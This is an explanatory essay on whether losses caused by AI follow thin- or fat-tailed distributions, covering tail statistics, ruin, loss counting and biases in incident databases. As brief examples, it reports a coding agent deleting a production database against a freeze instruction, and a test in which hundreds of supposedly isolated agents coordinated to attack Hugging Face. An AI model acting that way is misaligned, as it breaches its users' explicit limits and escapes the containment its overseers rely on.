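# Whether Losses Caused by AI Are Thin-Tailed or Fat-Tailed, and What Evidence Could Show It

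## Thin tails, fat tails and why the difference matters for AI harm

The tail of a loss distribution covers the largest and rarest losses. Tails differ greatly between kinds of harm. Falls from ladders kill people one at a time, and no single fall noticeably changes a country's yearly total. Most epidemics kill few people by historical standards, but a rare one kills tens of millions. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue against comparing the two death counts directly, because an average can describe the danger from falls well but badly understate the danger from epidemics.

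It is still unclear whether losses caused by AI are thin-tailed or fat-tailed. Many of the known cases are small. An Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from Replit deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight), describes both cases but warns of larger losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could hit thousands of policyholders together. Perrier (2025) notes in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* that there is little empirical data on AI risk. The incidents so far are a fair sample of what is coming if AI losses are thin-tailed, like those from ladder falls. But if they are fat-tailed, like those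 from epidemics, a few events will make up most of the total, and the worst may not have happened yet.

### Thin, heavy and fat

The severity of an event is the size of its loss, in money, deaths or some other stated unit. The survival function S(x) gives the probability that a loss exceeds x:

S(x) = P(X > x)

If losses are in millions of dollars and S(10) = 0.01, one loss in a hundred exceeds $10 million. The classes of tail differ in how fast S(x) falls as x grows.

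A distribution is thin-tailed if S(x) falls at least as fast as an exponential. The exponential distribution with mean m has S(x) = e^(−x/m), so each extra unit of loss cuts the probability by the same factor. The normal and gamma distributions are also thin-tailed. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) formally defines a thin-tailed distribution as one where the average of e^(tX) is finite for some positive t. If that average is infinite for every positive t, the distribution is heavy-tailed and S(x) falls more slowly than any exponential.

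Fat-tailed distributions are the heavy-tailed ones whose tail follows a power law. In the simplest case, the Pareto distribution,

S(x) = (u/x)^α for x above u

where u is the threshold at which the power law begins and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. A loss ten times larger is 10^α times rarer, wherever on the scale one starts: 32 times rarer if α is 1.5, and 100 times rarer if α is 2. Many writers use "fat" and "heavy" as synonyms. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, keeps them apart, because some heavy tails are not power laws.

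The lognormal is the main example of a distribution that is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed. Its logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives S(x) = ½ erfc[(ln x − μ)/(σ√2)], where erfc is the complementary error function. Corral describes it as a sort of power law whose exponent rises slowly with x, and very slowly when σ is large. Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), adds that a lognormal behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very fat-tailed one when its variance is high. Finding that losses are lognormal is therefore not reassuring if their variance is high.

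Any distribution with an upper limit counts as thin-tailed under the formal test. Every real loss has such a limit, if only the world's population or wealth, so the test would classify all real losses as thin-tailed. It is more useful to ask whether a power law holds below that limit, over the range of losses that people care about.

### The same average, three different futures

Suppose the average loss is 1, say $1 million. The exponential then has S(x) = e^(−x). A Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 has mean αu/(α − 1) = 3u, so the threshold u must be 1/3, and S(x) = (1/(3x))^1.5. A lognormal with μ = −2 and σ = 2 also has a mean of 1.

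| Chance of a loss above | Exponential | Lognormal (σ = 2) | Pareto (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.016 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00048 | 0.00019 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.0000042 | 0.0000061 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 0.00000001 | 0.00000019 |

Out of 100,000 losses, we should expect about five above 10 and virtually none above 100 if they follow the exponential distribution, but about 600 above 10 and 19 above 100 if they follow the Pareto. Typical losses are similar under both, though somewhat smaller under the Pareto, which has a median of 0.53 compared with 0.69 for the exponential.

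The lognormal column shows why a lognormal is hard to tell from a power law. The lognormal gives a higher chance than the Pareto of a loss above 10 or 100 times the average, and a lower chance only starting somewhere between 500 and 1,000 times the average. A record of a few hundred losses will seldom contain anything that large. Corral had this problem with the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics, which Cirillo and Taleb had called extremely fat-tailed. A power law with α of about 0.34 fitted the tail acceptably, and so did a lognormal. Only the lognormal has a finite mean, so the record doesn't show whether a finite average death toll exists.

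### What the exponent decides

A power law without a cap has a finite mean only if α exceeds 1 and a finite variance only if α exceeds 2. More generally, the average of X^m is finite only when m is less than α.

Any list of losses has a finite average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that in such cases the average varies enormously from one sample to the next and does not settle as the samples grow. Its estimates for the intensity of wars and of solar flares both fall in the infinite-mean range, with α at about 0.8.

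Newman lists these as 1.80 and 1.83, which can mislead readers comparing sources, because he reports the exponent of the density, the function whose area gives probabilities. A power law's density falls as x^−(α+1), so its exponent is one higher than the tail exponent α. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) also reports the density exponent, but calls it α. Its typical range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to a tail exponent between 1 and 2, where the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

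A third convention, from extreme-value statistics, describes the amount y by which a loss exceeds the threshold with the generalized Pareto distribution, S(y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. For fat tails, ξ = 1/α. When ξ is zero the distribution is exponential, and when ξ is negative it has an upper limit.

| Tail exponent α | Density exponent | Shape ξ | A tenfold larger loss is rarer by a factor of | Mean | Variance |
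|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 32 | finite | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 100 | finite | infinite |
| 3 | 4 | 0.33 | 1,000 | finite | finite |

At least one model of AI risk already uses the generalized Pareto distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts from data on conventional warehouse robots and adds a small probability ε that an AI-driven robot fails in an extreme way, with severity drawn from a generalized Pareto with positive ξ. It proposes that experts choose ε and ξ by judgement until data are available, so the fat tail in that model is an assumption.

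### How the largest loss grows

The worst loss on record depends on how many losses the record contains. The largest of n losses should lie near the size x that one loss in n exceeds, which is the solution to S(x) = 1/n. This gives x = ln n for an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and x = u·n^(1/α) for a Pareto distribution.

| Number of losses | Largest, exponential | Largest, Pareto (α = 1.5) |
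|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 155 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3,333 |

When the number of losses grows tenfold, the record loss rises by 2.3 under the exponential distribution and by a factor of 4.6 under the Pareto. (Newman's exact formula for the expected maximum gives values about 2.7 times higher than the rough Pareto figures, but they grow at the same rate.) After a hundred losses, the two records are close enough to be mistaken for each other.

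Fat tails also concentrate the total harm in fewer events. With α = 1.5, the largest 1% of losses account for about 22% of all the harm, against 6% under the exponential. With α = 1.1 the share is 66%. When α is below 1, as Corral notes, the largest loss and the sum of all losses both grow as n^(1/α), so the single worst event keeps a sizeable share of the total however long the record becomes. A lower α also widens the gap between the largest loss and the second largest. Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, put the ratio between them at around 2^(1/α), which is 1.6 for α = 1.5 and 4 for α = 0.5.

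The two distributions also differ in how likely a very bad year is to come from a single loss. Under the exponential, one loss above 20 is exactly as likely as two given losses both above 10, since e^(−20) is e^(−10) squared. Under the Pareto with α = 1.5, the single loss is 58 times as likely as the pair. In Taleb's illustration, two strangers with a combined height of 4.1 metres are probably each about 2.05 metres tall, but if two strangers have a combined wealth of $36 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

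### What hangs on the answer

First, the type of tail affects whether fixing small accidents protects against large ones. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month. It faces claims of $5 million about once a year and $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of $N million occur every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent fires of that kind. Within a few decades it has eliminated 95% of fires, but according to the essay its expected loss is still infinite, because the once-a-century fires have different causes.

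The essay draws a stronger conclusion than its numbers support. If claims of N million *or more* occur every N^1.5 months, as the yearly and ten-yearly figures suggest, then α is 1.5 and the mean is finite, at about $3 million a month if the power law holds from $1 million up. Preventing all losses up to $25 million would then remove 80% of the expected loss. The mean is infinite only if 1.5 is the density exponent, which makes α 0.5, and preventing the same losses would then leave the expected loss infinite. So a fat tail does not by itself make piecemeal fixing futile. How much such fixing achieves depends on the exponent and on any cap on losses. Commenters on the essay pointed out that an insurer's policy limits bound what it can pay.

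AI developers face a similar choice. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from their use how to make the next one safe. OpenAI bases this approach on its view that AI progress is continuous, but concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". Even if capability rises smoothly, the losses from any one generation of systems can be fat-tailed.

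Fat tails also make averages harder to estimate. Taleb calculates how many observations it takes to estimate a mean as precisely as 30 observations do under a normal distribution. For stable distributions, which have power-law tails when α is below 2, it takes between 567 and 737 at α = 1.5, depending on skew, and between about 575,000 and 1.9 million at α = 1.25. In the Pareto example, 81% of losses fall below the true mean, so the average of a short record will usually be too low, and an insurer who sets premiums from it will usually charge too little.

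The worst past loss is also a poor guide. Taleb gives the example of a levee built to withstand the highest flood on record, even though that flood must itself have exceeded the previous record. In the worked example, a loss that has passed 10 has an expected size of 11 under the exponential and 30 under the Pareto. Once it has passed 100, the figures are 101 and 300, so under the Pareto there is no typical large loss to prepare for.

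The absence so far of a giant AI loss is some evidence for a thin tail, but not much. A run of 100 losses has a 54% chance of containing none above 10 under the Pareto and a 99.5% chance under the exponential, so such a run favours the exponential by less than two to one. But one enormous loss can all but rule out a thin tail. Taleb gives the example of the Argentine stock market, where a single day, 12 August 2019, changed what people could reasonably believe about the tail.

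Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base a policy on the distinction between thin and fat tails. The precautionary principle places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action. It would forbid nearly everything if applied to every risk, so they reserve it for harm that is both fat-tailed and system-wide. They recommend rigorous risk management for fat-tailed harm that stays local, and less than that for thin-tailed harm. Cost-benefit analysis, they argue, works when the potential loss is bounded and people can learn from a mistake, and system-wide fat-tailed harm may meet neither condition. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, because the crops spread, but not to small-scale nuclear energy, because the damage from an accident stays local. The verdict on crops is more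 contestable, because it relies on reasoning about how harm could spread, without an estimated tail exponent. They reply that when harm is irreversible, evidence comes too late to be useful.

### A fat tail is not the same as ruin

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a firm's bankruptcy or a species' extinction. It can happen without a fat tail. *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* (2013) notes that if an insurer's average claims exceed its income, ruin is certain whatever capital it starts with. This is true even when claims are thin-tailed. Ruin also becomes likely when a small risk is repeated often enough, since a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin, taken 10,000 times, adds up to a 63% chance.

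The tail of the loss distribution determines how much protection a reserve provides. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) sets out the standard results for an insurer with steady premiums and random claims. The probability of eventual ruin falls exponentially with starting capital when claims are thin-tailed. When they are heavy-tailed, it falls only as fast as the area under S(x) beyond that capital, which for a power law shrinks as capital to the power −(α − 1).

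An insurer that charges 20% more than its expected claims and holds capital worth 100 average claims has about a 5 in 100 million chance of eventual ruin if claims are exponential. With the Pareto claims of the worked example, the chance is a little under one in five, and cutting it to about 2% takes a hundred times the capital. Selling more policies helps only to a limited extent. *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) defines ruin as a single claim larger than all premium income, and finds that even under conservative capital requirements the probability of ruin falls only as a power of the number of policies.

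A fat tail can exist with little or no prospect of total ruin, and people who study the same kind of disaster disagree about that prospect. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, extends power laws for wars and earthquakes and predicts that most of the expected harm lies in events that kill most people on Earth. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds that large events account for most of the expected harm, with 98.8% of expected annual conflict deaths coming from conflicts that kill at least 0.01% of the world's population. Yet across its best-fitting distributions, the median annual probability that a conflict causes extinction is zero. Both results depend on how a curve behaves at sizes far beyond any recorded war, where there are no data to check it.

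## Choosing what counts as one loss and how to measure it

A tail exponent describes a list of losses, and an analyst has to decide what counts as one loss, because no fitting method can settle that. Suppose a faulty software update costs 10,000 firms $1 million each. The analyst can enter this as 10,000 losses of $1 million or as one loss of $10 billion. If each firm is an entry, all the entries are the same size and the list has no tail, but if each event is an entry, this one may exceed all the others combined.

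### One event or ten thousand

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike shut down computers around the world. AI did not cause the outage, but the estimates show how much the size of a loss depends on whether losses are counted by event or by firm. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) puts the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage affected 125 of them, at an average loss of $44 million each, and sector averages ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines. A list of events would record the outage as one loss, more than 120 times the average loss per firm.

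A firm setting its reserves needs to know the losses per firm, since it will bear only its own, and so does an insurer pricing a single policy. But an insurer with thousands of policies, or a government, needs to know the losses per event, because the losses from one event arrive together. *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events*, by the insurer Chubb, describes a systemic event as one that hits many entities "in a single act". Chubb wants reinsurers to cover cyber losses event by event, as they do for property catastrophes, and notes that this requires a clear definition of the event.

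Anyone asking whether a few events dominate the total harm also has to count by event. Counting this way matters statistically too, because most fitting methods treat entries as independent, and 10,000 losses from one update are effectively one observation. Entering them separately makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Losses can have a different tail when counted per event than when counted per firm. If every firm hit by an event loses the same amount, but the number of firms hit follows a power law with α = 1.2, then losses per event also have α = 1.2. More generally, if the number of victims and the loss per victim are independent, and both have power-law tails and finite means, the total loss per event has the smaller of the two exponents. So thin-tailed losses to individual users are no evidence against fat-tailed losses per event.

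It is often unclear where one AI event ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database's editors could file the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Popular chatbots raise the same problem, since a small error rate among millions of users produces thousands of nearly identical failures. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed filing such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, because editors lack the time to index each one in depth. If a database linked every variant to its incident, an analyst could count the variants separately or as one loss.

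*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident, and finds 9,001 incidents in three databases. But there is no agreed standard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments.

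AI agents also make it harder to decide what counts as one loss. Globaia's *The Risks* describes an internal OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Globaia lists this as one incident. That seems right for measuring losses, since the agents acted together, but a count of misbehaving agents would be in the hundreds.

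Inconsistent counting can make losses look fat-tailed when they aren't. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total. Nearly all of the 2025 harms came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm. Entries rose sixfold and harms at least 5,000-fold, while their separate estimate of how many such conversations US users had rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. A tail fitted to harms per entry would include two extremely large values that don't represent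 single events.

### Money, deaths and harms without a price

Converting dollars to euros leaves α unchanged, but measuring losses in money instead of people affected may change it. If the cost of an event grows as the number of people affected to the power b, the exponent for money is the exponent for people divided by b. Suppose α is 0.8 for people affected, and b is 0.7 because compensation per person shrinks in large cases. Then α for money is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so the mean loss is infinite when measured in people affected but finite in dollars.

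Even a loss measured in money can be stated as an amount or as a share of revenue, and the choice affects how losses compare. The average affected airline lost 24 times as much to the CrowdStrike outage as the average affected manufacturer. As a share of sector revenue, the airlines' loss was more than 400 times the manufacturers' loss.

Deaths are easy to define but hard to combine with money. California's law on the most powerful AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An earlier version of a similar New York law, which Sidhu and colleagues describe, set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion. Treating the two thresholds in each law as equivalent would value one death or serious injury at $20 million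 in California and $10 million in New York, though neither legislature was setting a price. An analyst who puts deaths and money on one scale has to choose a dollar value for a death, and that choice affects whether the deadliest or the most expensive events rank as the largest losses.

The number of people affected is often the only figure available, but it is a crude measure because it counts a user who got a wrong answer the same as a Dutch parent whose child went into foster care.

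Some harms have no agreed unit. Paeth and colleagues describe a taxonomy that separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, where it can be hard to know whether any harm occurred. One entry in their database concerns YouTube allegedly recommending election-fraud content mostly to people who already doubted the result. If that damaged political life, nobody can say by how much. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make drug harms countable. Their model adds up the losses from a random number of events, and they stress that nobody can specify the distribution of loss sizes without knowing something about what could go wrong. It is probably better to leave harms without a unit out of the fit, and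 to say that the resulting exponent doesn't cover them, than to invent prices for them.

The rule for which losses to include can also bias the result. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on when providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, says that serious property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The threshold is therefore €1,000 for a €20,000 car and €50 million for a €1 billion power station. A list that followed this rule could include just over €1,000 of damage to the car and leave out €10 million of damage to the power station. This would bias tail-fitting methods, which assume that the list contains every loss above a chosen size, or at least a fair sample of them.

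### What AI caused and what it added

The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system is "implicated". The European Commission's draft is stricter, and counts an AI malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This includes indirect causation, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. The draft excludes harm from uses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. California's law requires that the model "materially" contributed, and disregards information that people could have found in similar form elsewhere. Paeth and colleagues warn that it is sometimes impossible to know what would have happened without the AI.

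For each event on the list, the analyst has to choose whether to record the whole loss or only the part that AI added. Suppose fraud losses already follow a power law with α = 1.5, and AI tools let criminals steal 25% more each time. Losses above any given large size become 40% more common, since 1.25^1.5 is 1.40, but α is still 1.5, both for the whole loss and for the added part alone. A fat tail in AI-assisted fraud losses could therefore come entirely from the fat tail that fraud losses already had.

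Testing whether AI changes the tail requires comparing the same activity with and without AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* sets up this comparison for a logistics firm whose work has three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Each stage has its own distribution of costs or delays. The method swaps one stage's distribution for an AI version, reruns the simulation and compares the chances that the total exceeds a given size. AI could lower the average by reducing routine errors and still fatten the tail, although the fat tail in this model is an assumption.

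Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should also subtract the harm that AI prevents. That makes sense for deciding whether to deploy a system, but fitting a tail requires gross losses, because net harm can be negative and a power law describes only positive amounts.

### Mixing different kinds of harm

Suppose that 99% of events have α = 3 and 1% have α = 1, with the same minimum loss u. The survival function is

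S(x) = 0.99(u/x)³ + 0.01(u/x)

The two terms are equal when (x/u)² = 99, at about ten times the minimum. Most losses above that size are of the rare kind. The last column below gives the exponent someone would infer from only the part of the curve around each size.

| Loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Chance of a larger loss | Share of larger losses from the α = 1 kind | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
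| 2 | 0.13 | 4% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.0099 | 20% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.00037 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.00010 | 99% | 1.0 |

A record of 1,000 such events would show little sign of the fatter tail. It would contain about ten events of the fatter-tailed kind, and about nine of those would be smaller than ten times the minimum. There is a 90% chance that no event in the record would exceed a hundred times the minimum. A standard estimate of α, one divided by the average of ln(x/u), would be about 2.9, which implies a finite mean and variance, even though the true mean is infinite if losses have no cap.

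If someone labelled the ten events and fitted them separately, the same formula would give a value below 2 about 97% of the time. Ten losses are a very small sample, but fitting them separately is more informative here than fitting all thousand losses together.

The rarer the fat-tailed kind of loss is, the larger losses must be before it predominates. If it made up 0.1% of events, it would predominate above 32 times the minimum loss. The kind with the smallest exponent always predominates among large enough losses, but a cap may stop losses from getting that large. "AI harms" may therefore have no single exponent, but one that falls as losses get larger.

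Failures and misuse are worth testing separately, because losses from defective products and losses from criminals who choose their victims have no obvious reason to have the same tail exponent. Existing collections often combine them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that its incident index mixes actual harms, misuse that companies stopped, and allegations from lawsuits. Existing labels may not separate them either, since the "system failures" category that Allmendinger and colleagues use includes attacked systems. An analyst who tries enough groupings will eventually find one with a striking tail, so the groups should be fixed before anyone looks at the loss sizes.

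### From severity scores to exponents

Many AI incidents have no loss figure, only a severity score. A score can yield an exponent if each step on the scale multiplies the damage by a known factor k. Suppose that events become r times rarer with each step. After s steps the damage is k^s times larger and the chance of reaching it is r^s times smaller. A power law requires that (k^s)^α = r^s, so

α = log r / log k

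The mean is finite only if events become rarer faster than they become more damaging (r > k). The variance is finite only if r > k².

Earthquake magnitude is a scale of this type. Each whole step means about 32 times more energy, and earthquakes become about ten times rarer, so α for energy is about 0.67. Scales for AI harm generally lack a known ratio of damage between levels. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the five severity levels in MIT's AI Incident Tracker as ordered groups, not as amounts, and *AI Harmonics* (2025) also uses only the order of its severity levels. Order is enough to rank harms but not to estimate α.

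Guessing the ratio of damage between steps doesn't help much, because the answer depends heavily on it. If events become five times rarer with each step, α is 2.3 when a step doubles the damage, 1 when it multiplies the damage by five, and 0.7 when it multiplies the damage by ten. If each step instead adds a fixed amount of damage, the same counts describe an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed. An open-ended top level is also a problem, because it groups a $1 billion loss with a $1 trillion loss.

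An analyst could estimate k from a sample of events that have both a score and a measured loss. The estimate would have to be accurate, because with r = 5, a k of 4 gives α = 1.16 and a finite mean, while a k of 6 gives α = 0.90 and an infinite mean.

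## What records of AI incidents can and cannot show

Public records of AI incidents come almost entirely from news reports. The records are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they seldom give the size of a loss, and which losses they include depends largely on what journalists choose to cover.

### How an event gets into the record

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in articles, court filings and social media posts. Human editors then decide whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an old one or falls outside the database's definition, which covers alleged harm and near harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 and found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. By the end of July, incident numbers had reached 1,618, according to a roundup by Atherton (2026), one of the editors.

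The database grew by fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and by 362 in 2025, according to figures from Stanford's AI Index that Globaia cites. This growth does not by itself show that harm increased. Atherton warns that editors often work through older reporting on one subject, which produces clusters. The batch for May to July 2026 includes a cluster of reports from Kosovo.

The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software rather than volunteers. The software groups news articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, and by November the OECD showed a total of about 18,935. Many entries are duplicates, because the monitor processes news in four-day windows and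 a later article about an old event can create a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

No one seems to have published a count of how many entries give a loss in money or deaths. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that public databases rarely if ever give dollar costs. News reports sometimes do. For example, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a scam that cost its victim $25.6 million. But an analyst would have to extract such figures from the articles one by one.

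### What the severity scores show

The nearest thing to a list of loss sizes is MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, in which a language model rates each incident in the AI Incident Database from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on 13 kinds of harm. Ten of these come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates severity from the list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings.

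*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* gives the most recent scores available, using an export of 1,498 incidents from 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1, ten scored 5, and the other 322 scored 0, 2, 3 or 4. A score of 1 can mean a small financial loss or none, since MIT puts incidents with no reported harm of a given kind in the lowest level.

The same paper ranks environmental harm as the most "concentrated" kind because nearly all incidents are at the lowest of the five levels for that harm. Its index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels, so the high rank is not evidence of a fat tail. An older version of MIT's tracker had only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

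We could borrow dollar values for the levels from another scale. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, describe a survey of experts that used a five-level scale with dollar ranges. Level 1 ended at $10,000, level 2 at $1 million and level 3 at $100 million. MIT's tracker has its own criteria, so applying these ranges to its scores is only an illustration. At most 332 incidents would then exceed $10,000, and ten would exceed some amount above $100 million. Losses more than 10,000 times larger would be at most 33 times rarer, so α would be below 0.4 and the mean would be infinite.

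News reports cover nearly every theft of $200 million but few of $20,000, so the record overrepresents large losses. That makes the result less alarming than it would be from a fair sample. Rating errors also make the tail look fatter, even when they are unbiased, because more incidents belong just below the top level than in it. If 100 incidents belong at level 4 and ten at level 5, and the model moves a tenth of each group to the other level, it will put 19 at level 5. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. MIT now describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts.

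Near misses cause a similar problem. In an earlier CSET scale on the AI Incident Database, harm is "severe" if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. A crash that kills two people can therefore get the same score as one that almost kills them. Uncertain cases can push scores up too. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents for *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and assumed the worst case whenever the reports didn't show whether harm had occurred. In one, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as if the decision had been wrong. Assuming the worst is reasonable for mapping the kinds of harm AI can cause, but it would distort an estimate of the tail.

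### Which way each bias pushes the exponent

An incomplete record can still give the right exponent. If every loss has the same 5% chance of appearing, the sample is small but α is unaffected. The estimate is biased if the chance depends on size. When the chance that a loss appears with a usable figure is proportional to x^c, a true exponent of α will look like α − c. For a true α of 1.5, this gives:

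| Chance of appearing if the loss is ten times larger | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Five times as high | 0.8 |
| Twice as high | 1.2 |
| The same | 1.5 |
| Half as high | 1.8 |
| One fifth as high | 2.2 |

So a modest preference for large losses is enough to turn a finite mean into an apparently infinite one.

Missing small events usually lower the estimated tail exponent. Those below the threshold have no effect, because a tail fit uses only losses above it. The estimate is biased when, even above the threshold, smaller losses are more likely to be missing than larger ones. An analyst can raise the threshold to a size at which nearly every loss becomes public, but may then have very few losses left.

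Press selection can make the estimated α too low or too high. Mengesha and colleagues list the features that make an incident likely to enter a database: it is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly due to AI, and its victims speak English and have the means to complain. Dramatic incidents tend to be larger, so favouring them lowers the estimated α. Language probably has little to do with size, so omitting incidents in other languages mostly just shrinks the sample. But slow harms can be very large in total. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises everyone in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that someone can report.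 If some of these harms are among the largest, leaving them out makes α look too high.

If every event is recorded twice, the estimate of α stays the same but looks more certain than it is. Large events probably get more duplicates because newspapers return to them for months, and this lowers the estimate by the same formula. If each entry gives only part of the loss, duplicates raise the estimate, because one large loss looks like several medium ones.

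Confidential settlements should raise the estimate of α, because companies have more reason to hide a large payment than a small one. Court claims are a poor replacement for the missing figures, because plaintiffs may exaggerate by a larger multiple in larger cases, which would give the claims a fatter tail than the payments. α would be unaffected if every plaintiff demanded the same multiple of the final payment, such as five times.

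Large losses can also be recorded under another heading, such as fraud, hacking or a software outage. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that when scams circulate on Facebook, reports name Meta but not the tools the criminals used. If nobody notices that AI was involved, the loss never enters the record. If a record should contain 100 losses with α = 1.5 but the five largest are listed elsewhere, the usual estimate of α rises to about 1.8, and more than a third of the total harm is missing from the record.

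Coverage probably improves steeply from small losses to middling ones, which makes α look too low in that range. Secrecy and misfiling matter most among the largest losses, where they make α look too high, so these effects don't simply cancel out. A true power law would then seem to have an exponent that rises with loss size, which is also the pattern a lognormal produces. Even a much longer record with the same biases could therefore point to the wrong family of distributions.

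### What mandatory reporting adds

Reporting laws could fix some of these problems, but so far they add little that outsiders can use. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports. California's law applies to only a handful of developers. It covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and doesn't require public disclosure. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. Wei and Heim note that China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023, but that rule concerns content more than losses.

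A complete list of AI losses above $10 million would be more useful for fitting a tail than thousands of news stories, so a high reporting threshold is not a defect in itself. But a threshold near $1 billion may produce no data for years, and an empty list is weak evidence about how often such losses occur. If losses that large happened once a year on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none for three years.

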